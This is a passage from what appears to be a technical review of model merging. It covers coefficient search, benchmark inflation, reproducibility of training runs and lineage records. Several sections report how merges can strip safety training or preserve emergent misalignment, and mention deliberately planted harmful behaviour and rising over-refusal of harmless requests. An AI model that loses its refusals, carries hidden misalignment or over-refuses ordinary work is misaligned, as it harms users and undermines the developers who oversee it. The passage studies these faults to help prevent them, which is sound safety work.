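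Joint training from the SFT model did slightly better on chat and worse on everything else. Starting from the general run instead nearly closed the gap but needed 1.7 times the training budget. T-Tech's earlier experiments at 8 billion parameters show how easily improving one skill can weaken another. Joint GRPO on instruction following and function calling raised ruIFEval from 73.1 to 80.1 but lowered English BFCL from 61.2 to 54.5. Adding the general reward raised English BFCL to 62.3 but lowered ruIFEval to 68.7.

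TIES scored below the SFT model on three of the five benchmarks, even with the best settings from its own grid search. The comparison with the two-stage merge is not quite fair, because the two-stage merge could also use different coefficients for different groups of weights.

### Does the merging order matter?

Tsymboi and colleagues report that the order in which runs are merged affects the result. Adding the general run last gave 69.0 on the in-house Arena, while the other two orders gave 65.1 and 66.0. They attribute this to SLERP, which can give a different result when the order changes.

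However, SLERP on models this close together is almost a weighted mean, which can produce the same model whatever order the checkpoints are merged in. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, found that their two fine-tuned models had a cosine similarity of more than 0.99987 to the base in every layer. MergeKit switches from SLERP to linear interpolation when the similarity exceeds 0.9995. T-Tech's GRPO runs, with a learning rate of one millionth, probably stayed at least as close to their anchor.

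The differences between orders are therefore more likely to come from the coefficients. With t_2 fixed at 0.8, moving a model to the last position changes its share of the merge. If T-Tech used the same coefficients for all three orders, the two lower-scoring orders used values tuned for the best one. A separate search for each order would show whether the coefficients are the cause. If SLERP is nearly linear here, all three searches should end at similar scores.

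### Further training

T-Tech noticed that merging had disturbed some surface formatting, such as the JSON structure of tool calls and the structural markers in answers, and tried to repair it with a short SFT run on the merged model. The best attempt raised the Arena-Hard score by 0.25 points but lowered the other four scores, by 0.4 points on ruIFEval, 0.4 and 0.6 on the two BFCL scores, and 1.5 on the in-house Arena. These changes are small, but the instruction-following and function-calling losses appeared in every version T-Tech tried, so it deployed the merged model without the SFT step.

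### Ways to set the coefficients

Equal coefficients and published defaults require no validation data or search. Equal coefficients suit runs that share a goal, but they dilute the skills of specialist runs. Ren and colleagues used defaults, keeping MergeKit's recommended weight of 0.5 for TIES and DARE in all their merges. A developer who tests only one merge also gets an unbiased benchmark score, for reasons explained below.

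Grid search needs validation questions for every ability that matters, and enough computation to generate answers from each candidate merge. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of runs. With five values per coefficient, three coefficients give 125 merges and ten give almost ten million. Developers therefore restrict the grid by giving several runs the same coefficient or tuning the coefficients one at a time.

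Evolutionary search works better with many coefficients. *Parameter Competition Balancing for Model Merging* (2024) uses CMA-ES, which draws a batch of coefficient sets from a normal distribution and scores the resulting merges. It then moves the centre of the distribution towards the best-scoring sets, reshapes its spread to match the directions that helped, and repeats. CMA-ES needs only a score for each merge, so it can optimise measures with no usable gradient, such as the share of programs that pass their tests.

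*Decouple before Integration* (2026) merges an SFT update with a reinforcement-learning update and searches for their two coefficients between 0 and 2. The search has two objectives, consistent answers and low perplexity. It uses the tree-structured Parzen estimator, which separates past trials into good and bad ones and proposes new values that resemble the good ones. The search ran 100 trials for each setting. For the Qwen models, the researchers picked the merge with the highest consistency. For Llama-3.1-8B, high consistency sometimes came with worse perplexity, so they picked the merge nearest to the ideal on both measures.

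Gradient descent can also learn the coefficients, as in Fu and Xue's method for successive DPO checkpoints. It handles many coefficients efficiently but requires a differentiable loss, preference pairs or other training data, and access to all the models being averaged during optimisation.

Whichever method developers use, they have to decide how to trade one ability against another. If they average all the benchmark scores, a large gain in mathematics can offset a worse score on refusals. They can avoid this by first setting minimum scores for safety, formatting and long inputs, and then maximising the other scores.

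### The cost of searching on a benchmark

A benchmark score has some error, because a different set of questions would have given a slightly different result. On a test of 700 questions, a model that answers 80% correctly has a standard error of about 1.5 points. When a developer tries many merges and keeps the one with the best score, that score is likely to be too high by chance.

Suppose that 50 merges are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The largest of 50 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.25 on average, so the top-scoring merge will look about 3.4 points better than it is, on average (2.25 × 1.5). The developer has gained nothing from the search, but can report an improvement larger than many in the merging literature.

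Merges of the same ingredients usually answer the same questions on the same test, so their errors are correlated. If an unusually easy set of questions raises every score by two points, that doesn't help one merge to beat another. With a correlation of ρ between any two merges, only the remaining part of the error affects the choice, and the inflation becomes

σ √(1 − ρ) × (expected maximum of n standard normal draws).

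The table gives the inflation in points for σ = 1.5.

| Merges tried | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 2.2 |

Most of the inflation in the winning score comes from the first few candidates, so even a small search is affected. If the merges differ in quality, the search does find better ones, but the winning score still overstates the improvement. For example, if true quality varies by 1 point and the independent errors are 1.5 points, the highest-scoring of 50 merges appears 4.1 points better than the average merge but is only 1.2 points better.

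T-Tech's results are consistent with this. Tsymboi and colleagues merged five combinations of late checkpoints from the three runs and reported the mean and spread of the scores. The deployed merge scores above the mean on all five benchmarks, by 0.58 points on the in-house Arena (where the standard deviation is 0.77) and by 0.08 to 0.5 points on the others. It may be a slightly better model, or the difference may be due to chance.

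### Held-out tests

The remedy is to score the chosen merge on questions that played no part in the choice. That score still has an error of 1.5 points, but the error is as likely to be negative as positive. This works only once, because a developer who dislikes the result, changes the coefficients and tests again is now using the held-out questions to choose the merge.

Holding out whole benchmarks is better than holding out questions from the same benchmark, since coefficients can also fit a benchmark's format or its scoring program. T-Tech used BFCL to make design decisions for its function-calling run and held out two other tool-use benchmarks, AceBench and τ²-bench. In a separate study of that recipe, the score on BFCL rose from 63.1 to 73.2, on AceBench from 54.6 to 73.0, and on τ²-bench from 31.5 to 38.2. The gains on the held-out benchmarks are good evidence that the training improved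 tool use in general.

A language model used as a judge should also be new. On the in-house Arena, T-Tech's model led Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, by 3.7 points when the judge was DeepSeek-V3, which was also used for the main results. Tsymboi and colleagues then gave the same answers to three other judges. T-Tech's model stayed in first place, but its lead was only 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6 points, so the ranking is more believable than the original margin.

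The developer should report how many merges the search tried, including those that used abandoned methods, different checkpoints from the same run or, for DARE, different random seeds. Without that number, a reader can't estimate how much the search inflated the winning merge's score. The developer should also test the plain mean, the anchor and the best single run on the same held-out questions as the winning merge, because only the questions on which two models differ help show which is better.

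### Why tests on the ingredients are not enough

Test results from the individual runs, however thorough, don't carry over to the merged model, because merging produces a new set of weights that nobody has tested.

Suppose that a model refuses a request when an internal score exceeds 0.5, and that the anchor gives some harmful request a score of 1.0. A mathematics run and a code run each lower this score by 0.3 as a side effect, so both models still refuse, at 0.7. If the developer adds the two updates at full strength and their effects add up, the score falls to 0.4 and the merged model complies. Averaging the two runs would have kept the score at 0.7, but averaging can lose a refusal that one run kept. If one run scores 0.9 and another scores 0, their mean is 0.45 and the merged model complies.

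Averaging can make models worse even when the runs share a goal. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) averaged all 2,415 pairs of the 70 image models released with *Model soups*. A substantial fraction of the averages got worse on both ordinary test images and unfamiliar kinds of images. Only pairs whose updates were well aligned improved on both. *Model soups* had reported that wider angles between updates tended to help, so the angle does not seem to be a dependable substitute for testing the merge.

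### Safety training lost in a merge

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues found in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024) that merging one misaligned model with safe models could compromise the safety of the result. They used a classifier to judge responses to a fixed set of prompts. To keep merged models safe, they generated synthetic safety data and included it when optimising the merge, a process that must be repeated for every new merge.

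*When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger controlled test. Each merge added one of two updates to one of three chat models. One was a harmless mathematics update, and the other came from a public "uncensored" model. Testing every combination with four merging methods and five coefficients from 0.2 to 1 made 120 merges. Each merged model answered 400 harmful prompts, and a response counted as harmful only if two classifiers both labelled it harmful. This rule matched the human labels on 84% of a sample of 100 responses.

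| Share of harmful responses | Before merging | With the mathematics update | With the uncensored update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | as low as 9% | up to 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | as low as 7% | up to 54% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 51–65% | 51–65% |

The range for Mistral covers both updates. The same kind of harmless update did no visible damage to two models and made a third worse. The apparent improvement in Qwen and Llama is mostly an artefact of how the classifiers scored requests for copyrighted text. The merging method hardly mattered, with all four methods agreeing to within 3.5 percentage points. This is less surprising given that each merge added only one update, so TIES had no sign conflicts to resolve.

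Ma and colleagues also found that merged models with equally good scores on fixed prompts could differ greatly in how well they resisted testers who tried to get around their refusals, so a developer needs both kinds of test. Much of the vulnerability was already in the original model and remained after merging.

Merging a model with its base version can also weaken safety training. A developer might do this to recover an ability that later training damaged, as Hugging Face did to restore SmolLM3's handling of long inputs. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) mixed instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their base models in proportions from 0.1 to 0.9. Safety scores on a test of toxic text fell as the base model's share rose, and levelled off near the base models' scores of about 43% to 60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed,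 staying between 60% and 62% for Qwen. The second result is only mildly reassuring, because the test measures what a model knows and is weak evidence of which requests it will refuse.

The same paper argues that such a merge is inherently at least as safe as the base model alone. This is plausible for two models with similar weights, but averaging doesn't guarantee it, because behaviour doesn't have to change steadily as the weights move from one model's to the other's.

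### Unsafe behaviour that passes through

Training a model on a narrow kind of harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can also make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This effect is called emergent misalignment. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, tested whether emergent misalignment survives a merge. They took two public LoRA adapters, one trained on bad medical advice and one on risky financial advice, and mixed them either with each other or with a harmless adapter of matched size.

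The table shows how much of the broad misalignment remained. For the merges of two misaligned adapters, 100% is the rate that linear interpolation between the two adapters' own rates would give.

| Partner's share of the merge | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, misaligned partner | 89% | 83% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, harmless partner | 78% | 37% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, misaligned partner | 92% | 88% | 92% |
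| Llama-3.1-8B, harmless partner | 77% | 19% | 1% |

This fits the shrinkage argument, since these runs shared a fault. The first and third rows are the relevant ones for a developer who averages many runs with the same reward model or preference data.

Merging with the harmless partner reduced the broad misalignment more than the narrow behaviour. With Qwen and the medical adapter, a partner share of 0.4 left 10% of the broad misalignment and 37% of the bad medical advice. Across four adapters and seven proportions, the narrow behaviour survived significantly better in 22 of 28 cases, and the broad misalignment survived significantly better in none. A merge could therefore pass a general safety test and still give dangerous medical advice, so the test should include questions from each ingredient's own training domain. All of these merges used LoRA adapters, and it is unknown whether full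 GRPO or DPO updates fade in the same order.

Some abilities do not appear in a merge. Zhou and Rodolà also studied models that answer questions about another model's internal activations. One model trained on two such tasks together named a hidden word 23.7% of the time. Neither single-task model exceeded 9.5%, and no merge of them exceeded 12.6%. If a safety behaviour depends on seeing two kinds of data in one run, merging separate runs may never produce it.

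Researchers have also studied ingredients with deliberately planted harmful behaviour, which is a good reason to merge only checkpoints of known origin.

### When two safety skills collide

Merging two runs can destroy the ability that one of them trained, even when both concern safety. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale and another to refuse harmful requests, then merged the two with equal weights.

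| | Correct harm grades | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading run | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal run | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

Every merging method preserved refusal but lost grading. The researchers attribute this to the relative size of the two updates. The updates were nearly perpendicular (a cosine of 0.011), but the refusal update was four to five times as long in each layer, partly because that run had about 29 times as much data. TIES resolved 73.5% of the sign conflicts in favour of refusal.

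Dataset size can't be the whole cause, because the plain average still graded only 10.5% of prompts correctly when Choudhary and colleagues cut the refusal data to match. Random guessing among four grades would get about 25%, so the merged models were probably not giving a grade at all. The grading run's refusal rate of 0.8% suggests that it answered almost everything with a grade, in which case the merge combined two runs that gave incompatible kinds of answer to the same prompt. Halving the grading update may also have been enough to lose the skill, which the original model lacked. Applying half of that update without the refusal update would test this.

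### Remedies

Most remedies try to protect the part of the weights that safety depends on:

- Thakkar and colleagues add a safety update to a specialist. In Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, simple interpolation between a domain update and an alignment update gave safer specialists that remained useful.
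- SafeMERGE works layer by layer and merges selected layers with those of a safety-aligned model.
- *AlignMerge* (2025) constrains the merge to stay close to a designated safety model, using a measure of how sensitive the model's behaviour is to each weight.
- Ma and colleagues estimate which directions in weight space carry refusal, and remove the part of a skill update that lies along them before merging.

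The last method needs no additional training data and can flag a suspicious update before the merge. Its designers acknowledge that it doesn't repair damage outside those directions or strengthen a model that was already weak. All of these methods still require testing the result, and each adds settings that a search can overfit. Choudhary and colleagues suggest a simpler method, scaling the updates to equal length, but did not try it.

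### What to test in a merged checkpoint

Each test below should compare the merge with the anchor and with the relevant ingredient, using the same chat template and sampling settings.

| Test | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|
| Tool calls and structured output | JSON that does not parse, missing markers |
| Requests that no available tool fits | A tool call anyway |
| Reasoning switched off, then on | Reasoning in the wrong mode, much longer answers |
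| Inputs of increasing length | A score that drops beyond some length |
| Harmful requests | Compliance, or a refusal followed by the content |
| Harmless requests that sound risky | More refusals |
| Each ingredient's own domain | A narrow fault that general tests miss |

Formatting faults may affect only a few answers in a hundred, so they barely change quality benchmark scores, but a single missing bracket can break an application. The right measure is the share of outputs that a program can parse, over thousands of requests. On T-Tech's own test, its merged model produced structurally valid tool calls 98% of the time, compared with 99% for the original Qwen3-32B.

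Merged models need a separate test for unneeded tool calls, because merging could weaken the effect of training against them while keeping the general tendency to call tools. T-Tech reduced these calls by adding training examples in which the correct tool was missing. In a check at 32 billion parameters, this raised the share of such requests handled correctly from 78.3% to 88.5%.

Answer length can reveal that a merged model has mixed reasoning modes, as it did in the merges by Wu, Yang and colleagues. Lost long-context ability is harder to notice because short conversations remain normal, so the test has to include inputs of the maximum length the developer advertises.

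A single overall safety score is not enough to test a merged model's refusals. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across 8 models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a merged model's safety may vary with the capability in use, so a developer who merges in a code run should include harmful coding requests in the refusal tests.

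Automatic scoring can also miss the most typical fault. *AlignMerge* describes merged models that open with a brief refusal and then provide part of the harmful content. A program that looks only for refusal phrases would count such an answer as safe, so someone has to read a sample of the answers to the end. A higher refusal rate is not always an improvement either. In the study by Choudhary and colleagues, the original model refused 7% of harmless requests, and the merged models refused between 19% and 27%.

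## Recording the lineage and rebuilding the checkpoint

A developer who finds a fault in a merged checkpoint may want to rebuild it without one of the runs, and a regulator or customer may want to check the developer's account of how it was made. Both tasks require a record of the checkpoint's lineage, meaning every run, dataset and merge that went into it. How much detail the record needs depends on what counts as rebuilding the same model.

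The strictest standard requires the rebuilt weight files to match the originals bit for bit. Anyone can check this by comparing the files' hashes (short codes computed from a file's contents, which change if even one bit does).

A looser standard requires only that the original model look like a typical result of the recipe, since rebuilding it with fresh seeds will produce different weights. Checking this takes several rebuilds. If five rebuilds score between 65 and 67 on a test and the original scored 72, the recipe is probably incomplete. Or the developer may have kept the best of many runs, in which case the original would be unusual even if the recipe is complete.

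The loosest standard is the same measured behaviour, meaning similar scores on a chosen set of tests. It is the easiest to check, but models with equal scores can work differently. The BERT copies described earlier did about equally well on ordinary sentences, yet some relied on matching words and others on syntax.

A developer can meet the strictest standard for the merge itself, but can usually meet only the looser ones for the training runs.

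### Why the merge repeats and the runs don't

Each weight in a merged model is computed from only a few numbers, one from each ingredient and perhaps one from the anchor. A program that reads the same files and does the same arithmetic in the same order will produce the same weights.

A training run involves far more arithmetic, and its result depends on the order of the additions because computers round after each operation. With three significant digits, for example, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that this matters particularly on GPUs, which add many numbers in parallel.

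*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism, where a computation gives the same result each time on the same machine, from bitwise reproducibility, where it gives the same result on different hardware. The deterministic mode in common training software provides only determinism. A developer who repeats a run on newer GPUs may therefore get different weights even with the same code, data and seed.

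Small differences can grow during training. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a study by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the initial weights led to very different final models. Runs from a common anchor probably diverge less, because fine-tuning usually stays in one low-loss region, but they still won't have identical weights.

GRPO is harder to repeat than DPO because the model generates its own training data. If a rounding difference changes one token and turns a wrong answer into a correct one, the advantages of the whole group change, and so does the update. The model then samples different answers at the next step. Fixing the sampling seed doesn't prevent this if the probabilities differ slightly. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, describe how the same model and prompt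 can give different outputs on different GPUs even when the model always picks the most likely token. They fixed the order of addition in the linear layers, which made those layers' outputs identical on three generations of NVIDIA GPU.

Timing can also affect GRPO. Some training systems generate answers on one group of machines and train on another. The training machines use answers as they arrive, so a delay can change which answers enter a batch.

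The grader may also change, and restoring the seed won't reproduce the run if the same answer now gets a different reward. If a language model behind an online service scored the answers, the provider may have since replaced it. A program that checks code may behave differently with newer libraries.

Gensyn, the company behind *OPEN-1B*, has tried to make a whole pretraining run repeatable. Its software adds numbers in a fixed order, controls when multiplication and addition round, and treats extremely small numbers the same way on every chip. It computes each random number directly from the seed and a position, and the data order doesn't depend on the number of GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues used the software to train a model with 1.6 billion parameters and published a checkpoint every 100 steps. Replaying the whole run on one machine is impractical, but many auditors can each replay individual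 steps and compare the results with the published ones.

This approach could in principle cover the runs behind a merge, with the merge as one more step to replay. But Gensyn's run used training text chosen in advance, whereas an auditable GRPO run would also need repeatable sampling and a grader that never changes. Fixing the order of addition also reduces speed somewhat.

### How much runs differ between seeds

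*WinDOM* (2026) gives an unusually clean measurement of how much GRPO runs vary. Three runs started from byte-identical weights and trained a two-billion-parameter model to click on the right part of a screen. Their accuracy differed by at most 0.9 points on the project's own test, and by 0.6 and 0.4 points on two outside benchmarks. The evaluation added no noise, because the model always picked the most likely token. When the researchers evaluated one checkpoint three times on different GPUs of the same type, it got 278 of 510 questions right each time.

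Other reinforcement-learning studies found similar variation. In *Search-E1* (2026), three GRPO runs of a model that searches for answers averaged 42.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. On a benchmark with only 125 questions, the standard deviation was 2.6 points. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write programs and found standard deviations of about 0.5 points or less for models with 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1 point for those with 7 billion.

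DPO may vary less between runs than reinforcement learning, as expected of a method that doesn't sample its own data. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) used DPO to improve a model's explanations of its internal activity. Across five seeds, DPO raised one quality score by an average of 0.089, with a standard deviation of 0.010. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated five sequences of training stages with three seeds each. Adding DPO generally made the results less sensitive to the seed, but its effect on a later GRPO stage differed between models. *SD-Search* (2026) suggests that SFT is also steadier than reinforcement learning, though the standard deviations it reports are nearly equal, at 0.7 and 0.8 points.

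An average over many questions can hide larger differences between runs. *CaveBench* (2026) tests whether models can work out a sequence of physical events. Two runs of KTO, a method related to DPO, scored 47.8% and 50.3% overall, but 35.0% and 41.5% on questions with four events. Both runs answered the same 200 questions, so the gap can't be due to one run getting easier questions. Two runs of SimPO, another method related to DPO, both scored 57.2% overall.

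The size of the variation also depends on which behaviour a developer measures. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing the seed of a 35-billion-parameter LoRA fine-tune affected its scores more than any change to the data or recipe. Yet all three runs always reasoned in Greek, as intended, and used between 132 and 152 words. A developer could therefore promise to reproduce the reasoning language with much more confidence than the score.

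Some apparent differences between rebuilt models come only from randomness in testing. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine fixed models with 20 sampling seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on small benchmarks. The AIME 2024 test has 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. A rebuilt model with identical weights could fail a comparison based on one attempt at each problem.

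### Whether averaging reduces the variation

An average of many runs may be easier to reproduce than any one of them, because seed-dependent changes partly cancel when the runs share a goal. In the earlier example of updates with length 1 and a cosine of 0.1, two separate runs end 1.34 apart. Two averages of five fresh runs each end 0.60 apart, but the cosine between their updates is 0.36, so they are still far from identical. If behaviour changes in proportion to the weights, the standard deviation of a score also falls by a factor of √5, for example from 1 point to about 0.45.

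Averaging reduces only the differences that arise independently in each run. If the developer has to use a new reward model, it can shift every run in the same direction, and that shift remains after averaging. A missing dataset or a wrong anchor can have the same effect.

Specialist runs benefit much less. In a merge of three domains, usually only one run supplies the mathematics skill. Giving that run a coefficient of one third shrinks its seed-dependent changes and the skill equally. Adding all three updates at full strength keeps the skill, but also keeps the seed-dependent changes of every run. If the updates are perpendicular, two rebuilds of that merge differ √3 times as much as two rebuilds of a single run.

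The seed studies above measured single runs, so the benefit for merged models is still mostly a prediction. One could test it directly by training eight runs with the same recipe, averaging them in two groups of four, and comparing the difference between the two averages with the differences between individual runs.

### Why precision belongs in the record

Repeating the merge exactly requires a record of the number format as well as every saved ingredient. In bfloat16, which keeps eight significant binary digits, neighbouring values between 1/64 and 1/32 are 1/8192, or about 0.00012, apart.

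Saving an average in this format can erase a one-step change that only one run made. Suppose a weight is 164/8192 in the anchor, or about 0.02, and some of four runs raise it to 165/8192. The mean rounds back to 164/8192 if one run makes the change, and to 165/8192 if three do. If two do, the mean is exactly halfway, and the usual rule of rounding ties to the even neighbour gives 164/8192. A merge stored in 32 bits would keep the unrounded mean in every case.

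The order of the ingredients also matters if the program does its sums in bfloat16. Take the case where three runs have 165 and one has 164. The gap between neighbouring values is two steps once the running total passes 1/32, and four steps once it passes 1/16:

| Order of the runs | Running totals after rounding | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 165, 165, 165, 164 | 330, 496, 660 | 165 |
| 164, 165, 165, 165 | 328, 492, 656 | 164 |

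Doing the sums in 32 bits gives 164.75 in either order, which rounds to 165.

Saving an intermediate result has a similar effect. In a merge like SmolLM3's, suppose one weight has an exact mean of 164.75 steps in the soup and a value of 161 in the long-context checkpoint. Combining them with coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 164.375, which rounds to 164. If the developer first saves the soup in bfloat16, 164.75 is rounded to 165, and the final merge gives 164.6, which rounds to 165.

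Such differences probably have little effect on behaviour, but they change the file's hash. Without a record of the precision, an outsider who gets a different hash can't tell at first whether the cause is rounding or an undisclosed change to the weights.

### A sample lineage record

A usable record for a three-run merge could look like this. The model is invented, and the hashes are shortened.

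```text
RELEASED CHECKPOINT
  name               assistant-1.0
  files              sha256 9c41...e07b
  number format      bfloat16
  later training     none

MERGE
  rule               anchor + sum of coefficient x update
  coefficients       maths 0.50, code 0.25, chat 0.25
  arithmetic         float32, runs added in the order above
  rounding           once, on saving; ties to even
  software           merge script 4be1...; library versions 77a0...
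  merge seed         none (the rule has no random step)

ANCHOR
  checkpoint         sft-07, step 4200, sha256 51d0...aa12
  tokenizer          sha256 e3c9...
  chat template      sha256 0b5f...
  parent             base-03, with its own record

RUN: MATHS
  method             GRPO, step 300 of 400
  checkpoint         sha256 a83f...19d4
  data               maths-prompts-v5, sha256 6d22...
  data order         sha256 c017...
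  grader             answer checker, commit 92fe...
  code and settings  commit 18ab..., settings 3e70...
  seeds              data 11, sampling 12
  hardware           32 H100 GPUs, driver and library versions
  answer log         sha256 f5b8... (answers, rewards)

RUN: CODE
  method             GRPO, step 250 of 400
  checkpoint         sha256 2c6e...70b3
  other fields       as for maths, with test environment 8d14...

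RUN: CHAT
  method             DPO, beta 0.1, end of epoch 1
  checkpoint         sha256 b790...4f6a
  data               preference-pairs-v3, sha256 44c1...
  label source       reward model rm-02, sha256 d9e5...
  other fields       as for maths, without an answer log

REJECTED CANDIDATES
  runs               chat-02, dropped for very long answers
  merges             36 tried; coefficients and scores 5a3d...

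TESTS
  used for choosing  list and results 1f90...
  held out           list and results c862...
```

If the answer log contains a GRPO run's sampled answers and their rewards, a developer can replay the training updates without sampling or grading again. The remaining differences between the replay and the original run come from arithmetic, as in DPO. A run of 300 steps with 64 prompts per step, 16 answers per prompt and 2,000 tokens per answer produces about 614 million tokens. At four bytes for each token and four for its probability, the log takes about 5 GB, less than a third of the size of an eight-billion-parameter checkpoint in bfloat16. To resume from the middle of a run, the developer also has to save the optimiser's internal state, which takes more space.

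An outsider can use the list of rejected candidates to estimate how far below the winning merge a rebuild from new runs is likely to score, though the list doesn't help compute the weights.

The record should identify each checkpoint by its hash as well as its name, because a name such as "latest" can point to different files over time.

### What existing formats capture

No common format contains all of this information:

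| Format | What it captures | What a three-run merge still needs |
|---|---|---|
| MergeKit configuration | Ingredients, method, coefficients, number format | How each run was trained, file hashes, rejected merges |
| Hugging Face model metadata | Base models and type of relationship, such as fine-tune or merge | Coefficients, training details, proof that the entry is true |
| AI bill of materials | Components, datasets, hashes, ancestors | Standard fields for coefficients and rounding |
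| Model signature | Signer and integrity of the files | How the signer produced them |
| EU AI Act documentation | Training methods, design choices, data, computation | Exact ingredients, seeds and coefficients |

A MergeKit configuration comes closest to a complete record of the merge itself, and MergeKit saves a copy with the merged model by default. However, the configuration may name an input model without specifying its exact version, and the developer sets the random seed for methods such as DARE on the command line, so the file doesn't record it. Even so, publishing the configuration would have shown which checkpoint went into SmolLM3's second merging step, which Hugging Face described only in words.

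Hugging Face's metadata is useful for searching but often missing. In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) analysed more than 800,000 models on the site and found that about 60% had no model card or one with nothing useful about the model's origin. After reading 500 of the better cards, they estimated that fewer than half of the better cards named the model's direct parent rather than an earlier ancestor. Research models have the same problem. *To Mix or To Merge* published its checkpoints in September 2026 for others to merge and distil, but the page for the SFT model, the anchor of its five specialists, carries a warning that the metadata is empty or missing.

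An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's components. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can represent a model's ancestors and datasets, and developers can put coefficients in free-form entries. But software that reads the list can interpret those entries only if developers agree on their names.

Model signing protects the files after release. The Open Source Security Foundation's tool, for example, hashes every file in a model's folder and signs the list of hashes. A valid signature shows that the files haven't changed since the developer signed them, but it can't confirm how the model was trained, because the developer could just as easily sign a false lineage record. Signing and timestamping the record on the day of the merge would at least make it hard to rewrite later.

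The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request. Under Annex XI, the documentation must cover the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin and selection of the data, and the computation used. A final merge is a significant design choice, so a provider should describe it. But a general paragraph about averaging several DPO runs might satisfy the requirement without giving enough detail to rebuild the model.

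The documentation the Act requires is not public, and models with open licences and published weights are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Merging uses almost no computation, so companies that only merge other people's models would rarely have to write the documentation.

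### Testing a claimed lineage

An outsider who has the released model and all the ingredients can repeat the merge and compare the files. If the developer didn't disclose the coefficients, the outsider can estimate them with least squares. Let d be the released weights minus the anchor's. The best coefficients are the ones that minimise

‖d − (λ_1 τ_1 + λ_2 τ_2 + … + λ_K τ_K)‖².

The part of d that no choice of coefficients can explain is the residual.

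Suppose a developer merges the three toy updates used earlier to compare merging methods, τ_1 = (0.8, −0.3, 0, 0.2), τ_2 = (0.6, 0.5, −0.1, 0) and τ_3 = (−0.2, 0.4, 0, 0.3). The released weights differ from the anchor by d = (0.5, 0.075, −0.025, 0.175). Only the second run changed the third weight, so −0.1λ_2 = −0.025 and λ_2 = 0.25. The first and fourth weights then give

0.8λ_1 − 0.2λ_3 = 0.35

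0.2λ_1 + 0.3λ_3 = 0.175,

so λ_1 = 0.5 and λ_3 = 0.25. The second weight provides a check, since 0.5 × (−0.3) + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.075, as it should. The residual is zero.

The table shows what happens when the claimed lineage is incomplete or the merge isn't linear. In the third case, later training raised the third weight by 0.05.

| What the developer did | Runs used in the fit | Fitted coefficients | Residual as a share of d's length |
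|---|---|---|---|
| Merged all three | 1, 2, 3 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0% |
| Merged all three | 1, 2 | 0.39, 0.34 | 19% |
| Merged all three, then trained further | 1, 2, 3 | 0.51, 0.24, 0.26 | 9% |
| Merged all three with TIES | 1, 2, 3 | 0.53, 0.67, 0.67 | 8% |

Leaving out the third run produces a residual and distorts the other two coefficients, which absorb part of its effect. The values 0.39 and 0.34 therefore don't describe any merge the developer made.

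A residual alone doesn't show whether the cause is a missing ingredient or later training, because both add a change to the weights that the known updates don't explain. If the outsider finds the missing checkpoint and adds it to the fit, the residual should shrink sharply. The toy model has only four weights, so later training could easily resemble some combination of the three updates. This would be very unlikely in a model with billions of weights.

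A TIES merge leaves a residual even when the list is complete, because TIES treats each weight differently. To check such a merge, the outsider should run it as claimed and compare the result with the checkpoint.

### Recovering published recipes

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool that does this for models on Hugging Face. The tool samples about 100 to 300 MB from the same positions in each seven-billion-parameter model, so if one model is a linear merge of others, its sample is the same linear merge of their samples.

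Fitting the raw weights would be unreliable because models with a common base are almost identical, so many sets of coefficients fit nearly as well. The tool therefore requires the coefficients to add up to 1 and fits the models' differences from one reference model, preferably the shared base. These differences usually point in distinct directions.

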